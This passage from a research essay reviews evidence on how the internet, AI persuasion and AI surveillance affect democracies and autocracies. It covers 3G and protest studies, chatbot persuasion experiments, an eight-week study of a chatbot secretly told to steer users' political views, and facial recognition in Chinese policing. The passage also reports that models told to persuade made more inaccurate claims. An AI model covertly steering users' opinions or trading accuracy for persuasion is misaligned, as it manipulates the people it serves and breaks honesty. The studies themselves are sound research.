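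Kalathil and Boas challenged the conventional wisdom that the internet undermines authoritarian rule in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* in 2003, and Evgeny Morozov argued in 2011 that autocrats could put the same tools to much worse use. Later events supported these doubts. Egypt's army removed the country's elected president in 2013, and Tunisia, the only country to become a democracy after the Arab Spring, began to lose that status when its president suspended parliament in 2021.

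How badly the forecast failed depends on the version. Diamond defined liberation technology by what it *can* do for freedom, so hardly any evidence could refute his version. Clinton's prediction that governments would be unable to control the internet could be tested, and it was wrong. China now has more than a billion people online and one of the world's most thorough systems of censorship.

### What the internet did inside countries

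The internet did have political effects, even though the forecast failed. The largest study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2022), combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps showing when each region got 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use. As 3G arrived, approval of the government fell on average, but only where the internet was uncensored. The fall was larger where governments censored the traditional press.

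People seem to have been getting accurate information about their governments through 3G mobile internet. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about secret offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose in regions with 3G. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G made people think better of their government.

The consequences for a regime depend on who benefits from the disappointment. In Europe, 3G reduced the vote share of incumbent parties and raised that of anti-establishment populists, but not that of other opposition parties. When a government loses votes because people have learned about its corruption, democracy is working as intended. The danger comes later, if the winners remove the limits on their own power. The study therefore shows that the internet made governments less secure, but only suggests how it could have made democracies less secure.

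In autocracies, the main hope was that social media would help people protest. The Russian social network VK started in 2006 at the university in St Petersburg where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied. It spread first to the home towns of his fellow students. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) compared these towns with towns whose students had attended a few years earlier or later. The two groups should differ mainly in how early VK arrived.

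In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Where VK had 10 per cent more users, a protest was 4.6 per cent more likely and attracted 19 per cent more people, according to the 2020 article, for which the journal later published a correction. VK increased protest mainly by making it easier for people to coordinate. It didn't turn them against the government, which had more support where VK had spread further. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, and VK had an effect only above a certain level of use. Both results fit Kuran's model of protest thresholds.

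The government survived the protests. Durov left VK in 2014, saying he had refused to give the security services data on Ukrainian protesters, and the company passed to owners close to the Kremlin. Like NTV, VK had a measurable effect before it lost its independence.

The other half of the forecast, that people would seek out news from abroad, was less accurate. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free tools to get around censorship. Access alone had almost no effect, because the students rarely used it to read political news. Chen and Yang then gave some students a temporary incentive to visit blocked news sites. Those students kept reading after the incentive ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and plans changed. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change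 Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that students newly exposed to the uncensored internet were 42 per cent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 per cent more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government.

Little of this knowledge reached other students. Using a simple model fitted to the results, Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. The students in the study were in the capital and were probably more curious about politics than most people, so demand for uncensored information may be even lower elsewhere.

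Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived out of range. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that access to Western television made people more satisfied with life under the communist regime, probably because they watched it largely for entertainment. Foreign media can threaten a dictatorship only if people want the political content that undermines it.

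### Different effects in democracies and autocracies

Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and politics in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2023). They often found associations that are good for democracy, such as more participation and better access to information, in autocracies and emerging democracies. Harmful ones, such as falling trust, growing polarization and support for populists, were more pronounced in established democracies. *From the web to the streets* (2017) similarly found that internet use made protests more common in autocracies but not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely.

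Xia, Ye and Debnath have since replicated the review's results, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up*. Because they re-examined the same review, their replication makes it less likely that the original analysis contains errors but adds little new evidence about the effects.

Part of the contrast comes from how one labels the results. Declining trust in government counts as a harm in Denmark, but an activist in Belarus would call it progress. The 3G study found lower approval of governments, which could be labeled either way. If digital media weaken whoever is in power, they could make democracies break down more often and autocracies democratize more often, and a count of articles can't show which rate rose more.

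### Did the internet change how often regimes change?

Several researchers have looked for such effects by comparing countries. *The Democratic Effects of the Internet, 1994 to 2003* (Groshek, 2009) found that countries with more internet use became more democratic. *The Weaponization of Information Technologies and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) found nearly the opposite for democracies.

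| Study | Countries and years | Result where more people used the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Groshek | 152 countries, 1994–2003 | More democracy |
| Rød and Weidmann | About 80 autocracies, 1993–2010 | No detectable change in the chance of democratization |
| Beacham and colleagues | 97 democracies, 1992–2021 | More backsliding |

The three studies cover different periods as well as different kinds of country. Internet use rose almost everywhere throughout, while the number of democracies rose until 2016 and then fell. So regardless of the internet's effect, a study that ends in 2003 will tend to find internet use associated with democratization, and one that ends in 2021 will tend to find it associated with democratic decline.

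In a later study from 2010, Groshek used each country's earlier record to forecast how democratic it would have become without the internet. Across 72 countries, he found no sign that the internet had made countries more democratic.

#### Autocracies

Rød and Weidmann asked why a dictator would allow the internet at all, a question earlier studies had mostly ignored. They found that autocracies with heavier press censorship expanded it faster. Each extra 10 points on Freedom House's 100-point scale of press censorship went with about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more internet use a year, a sizeable difference when on average only about 5 per cent of people in their sample were online. Income, growth, trade, civil war and population don't explain the pattern. The governments with the most to fear from free communication were apparently confident that they could manage it.

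They then tested whether internet use changed the chance of becoming a democracy, and found no significant effect. But the test was weak. In their main model, each percentage point of internet use changes the logarithm of the odds of democratization by −0.066, with a standard error of 0.062. For a rise of 10 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds therefore runs from

exp(10 × (−0.066 − 1.96 × 0.062)) ≈ 0.15

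to

exp(10 × (−0.066 + 1.96 × 0.062)) ≈ 1.74

times their previous level. The data are consistent with the internet cutting the odds by 85 per cent and with it raising them by 74 per cent. A strong, universal push towards democracy looks unlikely, but a moderate effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

They also divided autocracies into two groups by internet use and counted changes in Polity scores from 2006 to 2010. The less connected group had 11 moves towards democracy and none towards autocracy, compared with seven and eight in the more connected group. This is only weak evidence for the pessimists. The counts include small and temporary moves, and the 11 include Myanmar in 2008 and Sudan in 2010, neither of which became a democracy then. Less connected countries are also poorer and differ in many other ways.

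#### Democracies

Beacham and colleagues estimate that the yearly probability of backsliding is close to zero in a democracy where hardly anyone is online and about 20 per cent where everyone is. They attribute part of this difference to polarization. They argue that leaders who reject their opponents' legitimacy use social media to make supporters fear the other side, and that these supporters then tolerate attacks on democratic rules. The data support one part of this argument, since internet use was associated with greater polarization only where parties that reject their opponents' legitimacy were in government.

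Their main example is India, where internet access rose from about 4 per cent of the population in 2007 to almost 49 per cent in 2022. Over the same period, Narendra Modi's Hindu nationalist party came to power, polarization grew and the quality of democracy fell.

The difficulty is again that many things changed at the same time. Beacham and colleagues checked their result in many ways, including by comparing each country only with itself and by using alternative measures of democracy. None of the checks they list compares countries within the same year, which would remove changes that affected all democracies at once. In their other main check, they predict a country's internet use from earlier use in other countries, weighted by distance. That prediction also rises steadily over time, so it can't separate the internet's effect from other global trends.

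Beacham and colleagues also ran a placebo test of whether internet access affected democratization, expecting no relationship. Internet access was instead associated with significantly less democratization. This could be a real effect, but the same result would appear if internet access were a proxy for the worldwide turn against democracy. The researchers say they do not claim that the internet generally leads to democratic breakdown.

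#### No clear case

None of these studies convincingly shows that a new medium changed the rate at which countries become democracies or autocracies. The studies with the most credible designs couldn't have shown this, because they compare places under the same government, such as Russian cities with and without VK in 2011.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect from the internet. Much of the world went online between 2000 and 2018. On three of Treisman's four measures, democracies broke down in those years about as often as he would have predicted without considering the internet.

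### How autocracies adapted

The forecast did not account for autocracies' ability to control the internet through whoever owned the cables. State telecommunications agencies often provided internet access, and private companies usually obeyed government orders. For example, the Norwegian firm Telenor censored content in Thailand on the junta's instructions after the 2014 coup, according to Rød and Weidmann. The OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet filtering, found that 28 of the 34 autocracies it had examined censored political or social content.

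Censorship also doesn't have to be complete to work. Users who see a notice that a site is blocked learn that the government disapproves and is watching, and many will censor themselves. Even a filter that people can get around is enough if most of them weren't looking for forbidden news, as in Beijing.

Governments have since added other methods. They imposed 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, often during protests, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Building resilience against hybrid threats in the era of authoritarian technology*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that X agreed to Turkish demands to ban opposition accounts during unrest in March 2025. Zambia, which recently slipped back into autocracy, has passed cybersecurity laws that the regime could easily use against dissent, according to an essay featured in the Journal of Democracy's *How Autocrats Weaponize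 Cyberspace*.

Digital surveillance doesn't always keep a regime in power. In January 2014, protesters in Ukraine received a text message that began "Dear subscriber, you are registered as a participant in a mass disturbance". The government could identify people in the square and message them immediately, yet President Viktor Yanukovych fled the country a month later.

### What is different about AI

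The lessons about control probably apply to AI with little change. Governments can still decide which systems to allow, companies still have to obey local law, and a system that many people rely on is still worth capturing. Prior beliefs should matter too, although AI can adapt its message to them and German radio could not.

The Beijing result may carry over less well to chatbots. The students had to go looking for censored news, and few did. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay on Hong Kong may learn about the protests there without looking for them. An uncensored foreign chatbot could therefore weaken censorship more than the uncensored web did. A censored domestic chatbot could strengthen censorship, because users who get a fluent answer see no blocked page to alert them that something is missing.

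The VK result may not apply to chatbots either. VK led people to protest because they could see one another on the network. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't show anyone how many others share their anger, so even a chatbot that turned many citizens against a government might produce fewer protests than a social network that changed nobody's mind.

AI will also be harder to study. Radio and 3G spread from mast to mast, and hills blocked some signals, so researchers could compare neighbouring places with and without coverage. A chatbot usually becomes available to a whole country on the same day, and the people who start using it first differ from those who don't. Researchers will have to rely on experiments, national bans and other events that happen to change access, and they may learn less about AI's effect on elections than they now know about NTV's.

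## Cheap persuasion

Many researchers have run experiments in which they pay people to talk to a chatbot about politics. They mostly find that a short conversation changes political opinions more than a campaign advertisement does. It is harder to know how often people have such conversations when nobody pays them to.

### What one conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these, 76,977 adults in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, then rated it again. On average, agreement rose 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among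 people who had disagreed at the start, it rose 15.2 points more. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Tailoring messages to each voter, the focus of much of the worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point in these experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger sample, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

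Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model responds, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a model to predict which of a dozen replies would persuade best. With its help, an open model small enough to run on a laptop improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So a government or company can't keep persuasive AI to itself just by owning the largest model.

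The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and telling the models to present facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to present facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

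The errors don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A campaign that wants only to persuade doesn't need to lie, but it has little reason to correct a model's errors.

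### Conversations before real elections

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary, describes a test of this harder case that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model favored rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of this increase remained a month later. The effect was larger among the candidate's opponents than among existing supporters.

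The effect was much larger, over 10 points, in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few voters had fixed opinions. The team also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, according to Scientific American. In every country, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

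A 3-point move on this scale can change votes only among people near the middle or those deciding whether to vote at all, so it isn't the same as a 3-point change in votes. Someone whose support for Trump rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will still vote for Harris.

### Compared with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies comparing AI with people and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness. Newer models have done better.

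In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from late 2025 or shortly before on 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. Conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by about 14 points, and a video raised it by about 6. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The comparison favours AI somewhat, because the videos lasted a minute at most and the conversations took seven turns.

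In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test by comparing AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters to compete against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 275 human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary people to champions, outperformed the AI by more than chance could explain.

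The advantage came from speed and volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. The experiment covered only text, so it doesn't show how AI would do against a good canvasser on the doorstep.

The difference in cost may matter more than the difference in skill. Professional canvassers in the same project received £140 an hour, or £35 for a 15-minute conversation, so a million conversations would cost £35 million. A model can produce the same amount of text per conversation for well under £1.

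### From opinions to actions

Regimes depend on what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with an AI model made 14,779 adults in Britain more likely to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

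The versions of the AI that supplied facts were the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

This suggests that an AI system could start a larger movement by persuading a few of Kuran's hidden dissenters to protest first. Surveys of opinion would miss this effect because it doesn't require changing anyone's mind about the government. But signing a petition in Britain takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so we don't know whether a chatbot could persuade someone to join a march where the police make arrests.

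### When nobody is paid to listen

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

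| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect, partly because many participants never received the hidden message. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for this roughly doubles the hidden message's effect, to 0.068 standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36.

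The rest of the gap probably arises because a passing mention of basic income in a conversation about household budgets persuades people less than ten minutes of argument. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income heard the message more than twice as often as others, but their views moved no further.

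Participants who used the modified chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing more users. But participants used the modified chatbot about as much as the control group used theirs, although they were being paid to use it.

Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a real campaign. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. The study also made persuasion harder by changing only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also retrain the model or feed it biased sources. The confidence interval for the vote-like measure reaches 3.7 points, so the study does not rule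 out an effect large enough to decide many elections.

Everyday chatbot use offers few opportunities for political persuasion. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent of conversations.

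### Turning an effect into votes

A rough calculation shows how much each of these limits matters:

net shift = effect × share of voters reached × share of the effect that persists − the opponent's shift

Suppose a conversation shifts participants' votes by 4 percentage points, a campaign reaches 10 per cent of voters, and half the effect lasts until election day. The campaign would gain 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. The table compares this with other cases. The shares of voters reached and the 4-point effect are invented, but the effects in the last two rows come from the experiment on basic income.

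| Case | Effect | Reached | Persists | Opponent's shift | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign uses a persuasive chatbot | 4 | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Its rival uses one too and reaches 8% | 4 | 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| A campaign on a little-known ballot measure | 21 | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.84 |
| A company secretly steers its own popular chatbot | 1 | 40% | 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

The 1-point effect in the last row is an average over everyone who used the chatbot for eight weeks, so it already accounts for fading and for users who never see the message. The company gains twice as much as the campaign in the first row with a quarter of the effect, because it already has users and no opponent knows there is anything to answer. But the 1-point estimate is very uncertain, and it would probably be lower for a presidential election.

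If 0.2 per cent of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.4 points. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Michigan in 2016, which Trump won by about 0.2 points, but few elections are that close.

Even 4 points may be too high an estimate for a general election. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had, on average, almost no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. Vargiu and Nai estimate the effect of political advertising at less than one point. By the time of a general election, most voters have already chosen a party and hear from both sides. The people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

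### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. People can already find far more false content than they want, so making more of it adds little. Most people see little of it, and those who seek it out tend to have strong views already. Later evidence partly supports this view. Tailoring messages makes them little more persuasive, and ordinary users rarely encounter political persuasion. But a conversation with a good model is more persuasive than the fake articles and images that most people had in mind in 2023.

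One reply is that campaigns can start conversations about politics themselves. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and campaigns in India and Brazil use WhatsApp heavily. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. This could raise the share of voters reached, though most people who get a campaign text won't spend nine minutes debating it. Campaigns may also try to influence the sources that chatbots search, so that chatbots answer voters' own questions more favourably.

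Another reply is that AI can influence people without persuading them of anything in conversation. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn of groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, join online communities, coordinate with one another and adjust to what works. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same messages and were fairly easy to spot. A swarm could look like a few thousand people who had independently come to the same view. Schroeder and colleagues worry most that an invented consensus could become a real one, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think.

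Fake accounts don't share the low reach of chatbot conversations, because anyone who reads a comment thread sees them. The danger they pose also fits models of protest better than models of voting. Fake supporters of a government could convince its opponents that they are alone, and fake protesters could set off a real protest. Once people suspect that many accounts are fake, they may discount real ones too. That would hurt the opposition more than a government that controls the police, because the opposition depends on people seeing how many supporters it has.

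The argument about swarms, however, is a forecast, and no study has measured how a swarm affects an election or a protest. Platforms can look for coordination. People also judge public opinion from friends, polls and street crowds, which are harder to fake.

### What a ruler would do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, considers where those in power would want to move public opinion. He argues that they may prefer a divided public to a supportive one.

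In his model, a governing elite must choose between two policies, 0 and 1. A share p of the public supports policy 1, and the elite can adopt a policy only if a majority supports it. When p is exactly one half, the elite can choose either. The policy the elite wants depends on circumstances in each period. It wants policy 1 with probability π, regardless of what it wanted before, and gains a benefit H if it gets the policy it wants.

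Before choosing, the elite can move public support from p to p′ at a cost c(p′ − p). The cost is convex, which means that each extra point of opinion costs more to move than the one before. The elite's best result when it wants policy s is

V<sub>s</sub>(p) = max over p′ of { u(p′, s) − c(p′ − p) + β[πV₁(p′) + (1 − π)V₀(p′)] }

The three terms are the elite's benefit today, the cost of persuasion, and the expected value of starting the next period with opinion at p′. The benefit u is H if the majority allows the policy the elite wants and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the weight the elite gives to the future.

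Suppose shifting public opinion from p to p′ costs the elite k(p′ − p)². In a single period, the shift is worthwhile if this cost is at most H, so the elite's reach, the largest shift worth making, is √(H/k). With H = 1 and k = 25, the reach is 20 percentage points. If better technology cuts k to 4, the reach grows to 50 points, enough to turn a unanimous public into an even split.

#### One elite

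Suppose k is 25 and there are two periods that count equally. The elite wants policy 1 today, which 60 per cent of the public already supports, and is equally likely to want policy 1 or policy 0 tomorrow. If it does nothing today and wants policy 0 tomorrow, it will have to move opinion by 10 points, at a cost of 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. The expected cost of waiting is half that, or 0.125.

The elite does better by weakening its own majority now. Moving support from 60 to 56.7 per cent costs 0.028 today. Moving it the remaining 6.7 points tomorrow would cost 0.111, or 0.056 on average, for a total of 0.083. Kunievsky compares this to insurance, because moving the public across a nearby threshold costs little in either direction. He proves that a single elite never moves opinion farther from an even split, and that opinion stays evenly split once it gets there.

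This example depends on convex costs. Two small shifts in opinion cost less than one large one, so the elite benefits from starting early. If the cost were proportional to the shift, the elite would wait, because it might never need to move opinion.

#### Two rival elites

Suppose two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. When public opinion is near an even split, the next ruler can easily reverse whatever the current one has done. The current ruler may therefore push opinion just beyond the rival's reach, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because circumstances may change so that the rival wants the policy the public already supports.

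With k = 25 and 60 per cent support, a ruler who does nothing gets 1 today and 0 tomorrow. Raising support to 70 per cent lowers the ruler's payoff by 0.25 but puts support 20 points from the threshold, too far for the rival to gain by reversing it. The ruler then has an even chance of getting the right policy tomorrow as well, so the expected total is 1 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.25. A single elite would have lowered support from the same starting point.

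This table applies the two-period model to two starting points, with the ruler wanting policy 1 in each case.

| Starting support | Who competes | k = 25 (reach of 20 points) | k = 4 (reach of 50 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One elite | Falls to 57% | Falls to 57% |
| 60% | Two rivals | Rises to 70% | Stays at 60% |
| 80% | One elite | Stays at 80% | Falls to 70% |
| 80% | Two rivals | Stays at 80% | Rises to 100% |

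Cheaper persuasion lets a single elite break up a consensus that was previously too expensive to change. With two rival elites, it can raise or lower agreement, depending on where opinion starts. If the cost of persuasion, k, falls below 4, a rival can overturn even unanimous support, so neither elite can lock in its position. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, very cheap persuasion then splits opinion evenly under two rivals too.

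#### What the model omits

In this model, public opinion moves as far as the ruler pays to move it, whether the argument is good or bad, and the party out of power can't answer until its turn comes. Field evidence suggests that moving a whole country's opinion by even one point is hard, so a reach of 20 or 50 points would require technology that doesn't exist yet.

A more important limitation for questions about regimes is that public opinion never decides who rules in the model. Either one elite rules forever or two alternate on a fixed schedule, so the model can't show whether cheap persuasion helps a government stay in office or end democracy. It also measures polarization only by how evenly opinion divides, but a country can split 50–50 on a road-pricing scheme without either side hating the other.

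Even so, cheap persuasion could plausibly affect regime stability in one way. In Weingast's account, agreement among citizens about what counts as a violation protects democracy. A ruler who could cheaply divide the public over whether judges may overrule the government would remove that agreement, without needing to win over a majority. No experiment has yet tested whether AI can do this.

### Who gains

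If rival parties have similar access to AI and to voters, most of the gains cancel out. A better model gives only a small advantage. If a party reaches 10 per cent of voters and half the effect lasts, the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would shift the vote by less than 0.2 points. Open models also make such gaps hard to keep.

Unequal reach matters more. Suppose a government's chatbot reaches half of all voters and the opposition's reaches 5 per cent. If both have the same 4-point effect on the voters they reach, and half of it lasts, the government gains a net 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points. It could get this advantage by licensing only friendly providers or by blocking the opposition's accounts and messages. Russian television in 1999 shows how large an effect can be when most people receive a channel and have few alternatives. Cheap persuasion should therefore help incumbents most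 where they already control the media, making electoral autocracies somewhat harder to vote out. Incumbents could still lose, as Orbán did in 2026 despite years of restrictions on the press.

Where access to AI is open, it could help challengers who lack money or volunteers. A new party that can't pay canvassers could afford a hundred thousand AI conversations, if that many people agreed to have one. This would make incumbents less secure without favouring democracy or autocracy, because challengers differ in whether they respect the limits on power.

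The gains from AI persuasion are small compared with the penalty voters already impose on undemocratic candidates. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 3.5 points in realistic contests. A gain of 0.2 points would offset about 6 per cent of that penalty, and a gain of 0.9 points about a quarter. On this evidence, AI persuasion can decide a close election and so further weaken an already fragile democracy, but there is little sign that it has changed the point at which democracies become unstable.

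The companies that run popular chatbots have the reach that campaigns lack, as does a government that controls such a company. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert steering by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and comparing its answers over time. In a democracy with a free press, a company would have to expect exposure. Where the government controls both the chatbot and the press, outsiders might detect the steering in the same way but have nowhere to publish their findings.

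## Automated surveillance

An autocrat who can't persuade everyone can still look for the people who would organise a revolt. Secret police have always done this, but they never had enough staff to read every letter or listen to every call. Suppose the residents of a large city make a million ten-minute phone calls a day. Listening to all of them would take about 167,000 hours, or some 21,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. Software can now transcribe the calls and pick out the few that an officer should hear.

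### How surveillance could keep an autocrat in power

The police gain most from surveillance if they act early. In the ten-person society from Kuran's model, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, nine people end up protesting. If the police first arrest the person who would protest alone, nobody protests. If they arrest someone at random, an average of 4.5 people protest. To choose whom to arrest effectively, the police have to know who is likely to start a protest, and those people may have no criminal record. AI can search messages, calls and videos for signs that someone is planning or encouraging one.

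Better information also lets a government punish fewer people. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a dictator facing a few radicals, who would organise a revolt, and many moderates, who might join it. Mass arrests would anger the moderates and damage the economy, so a dictator who can't identify the radicals tries to keep the moderates content with welfare and public services for everyone. A dictator who can identify the radicals can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. In China, when a petitioner on a police blacklist books a train ticket to Beijing, a computer system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. Facial recognition could extend such tracking to people who never show an identity card.

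Surveillance can also deter people whom nobody is watching. Someone who expects a camera to identify them may stay at home, and their absence discourages others. This works even if the system is worse than people believe. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. AI makes the bluff more believable, because people knew that police officers could not watch all their footage but may believe that software can.

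Finally, a ruler can watch the officials and officers who might stage a coup. Plotters have to sound out colleagues, which leaves traces such as unusual calls or several phones going silent at once. Because a government already holds files on its employees, AI could search a few thousand officers' records much more thoroughly than those of a whole population.

Surveillance of the public may also reduce the danger from elites. Xu suggests that a ruler who can prevent mass protest relies less on soldiers to put it down, and conjectures that this lowers the risk of a military takeover. The United States Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) argues that surveillance technology gives protesters fewer chances to win over regime loyalists. But surveillance could plausibly increase the danger from elites instead. Whoever runs the system learns the secrets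 of the whole elite and could use them against the ruler. A ruler who acts on false alarms may also purge loyal officers and give the rest a reason to plot.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest is in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and political threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with contracts between local police and companies that make facial-recognition software.

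Police bought more AI after unrest. When a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, had about 18 more unrest events than usual in one quarter, its police signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

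Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local weather, such as thunder and rain, affects whether people elsewhere protest too. The researchers predicted unrest from the weather and tested whether the same protest-friendly conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

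In prefectures whose stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, favourable weather had about a quarter less effect, so weather that would otherwise have produced eight extra events produced six. A similar increase in AI and cameras together reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology.

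The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. The police also chose where to install AI, although they had no control over the weather. Only a quarter of the events were protests, and few of those can have threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

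Still, they found that unrest leads the police to buy AI, which then weakens the next disturbance. This kind of response would make an autocracy an attractor. The purchases also improve the technology. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these products were for commercial customers, so the regime's demand for control supported an industry that could then sell it better tools.

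### Exports

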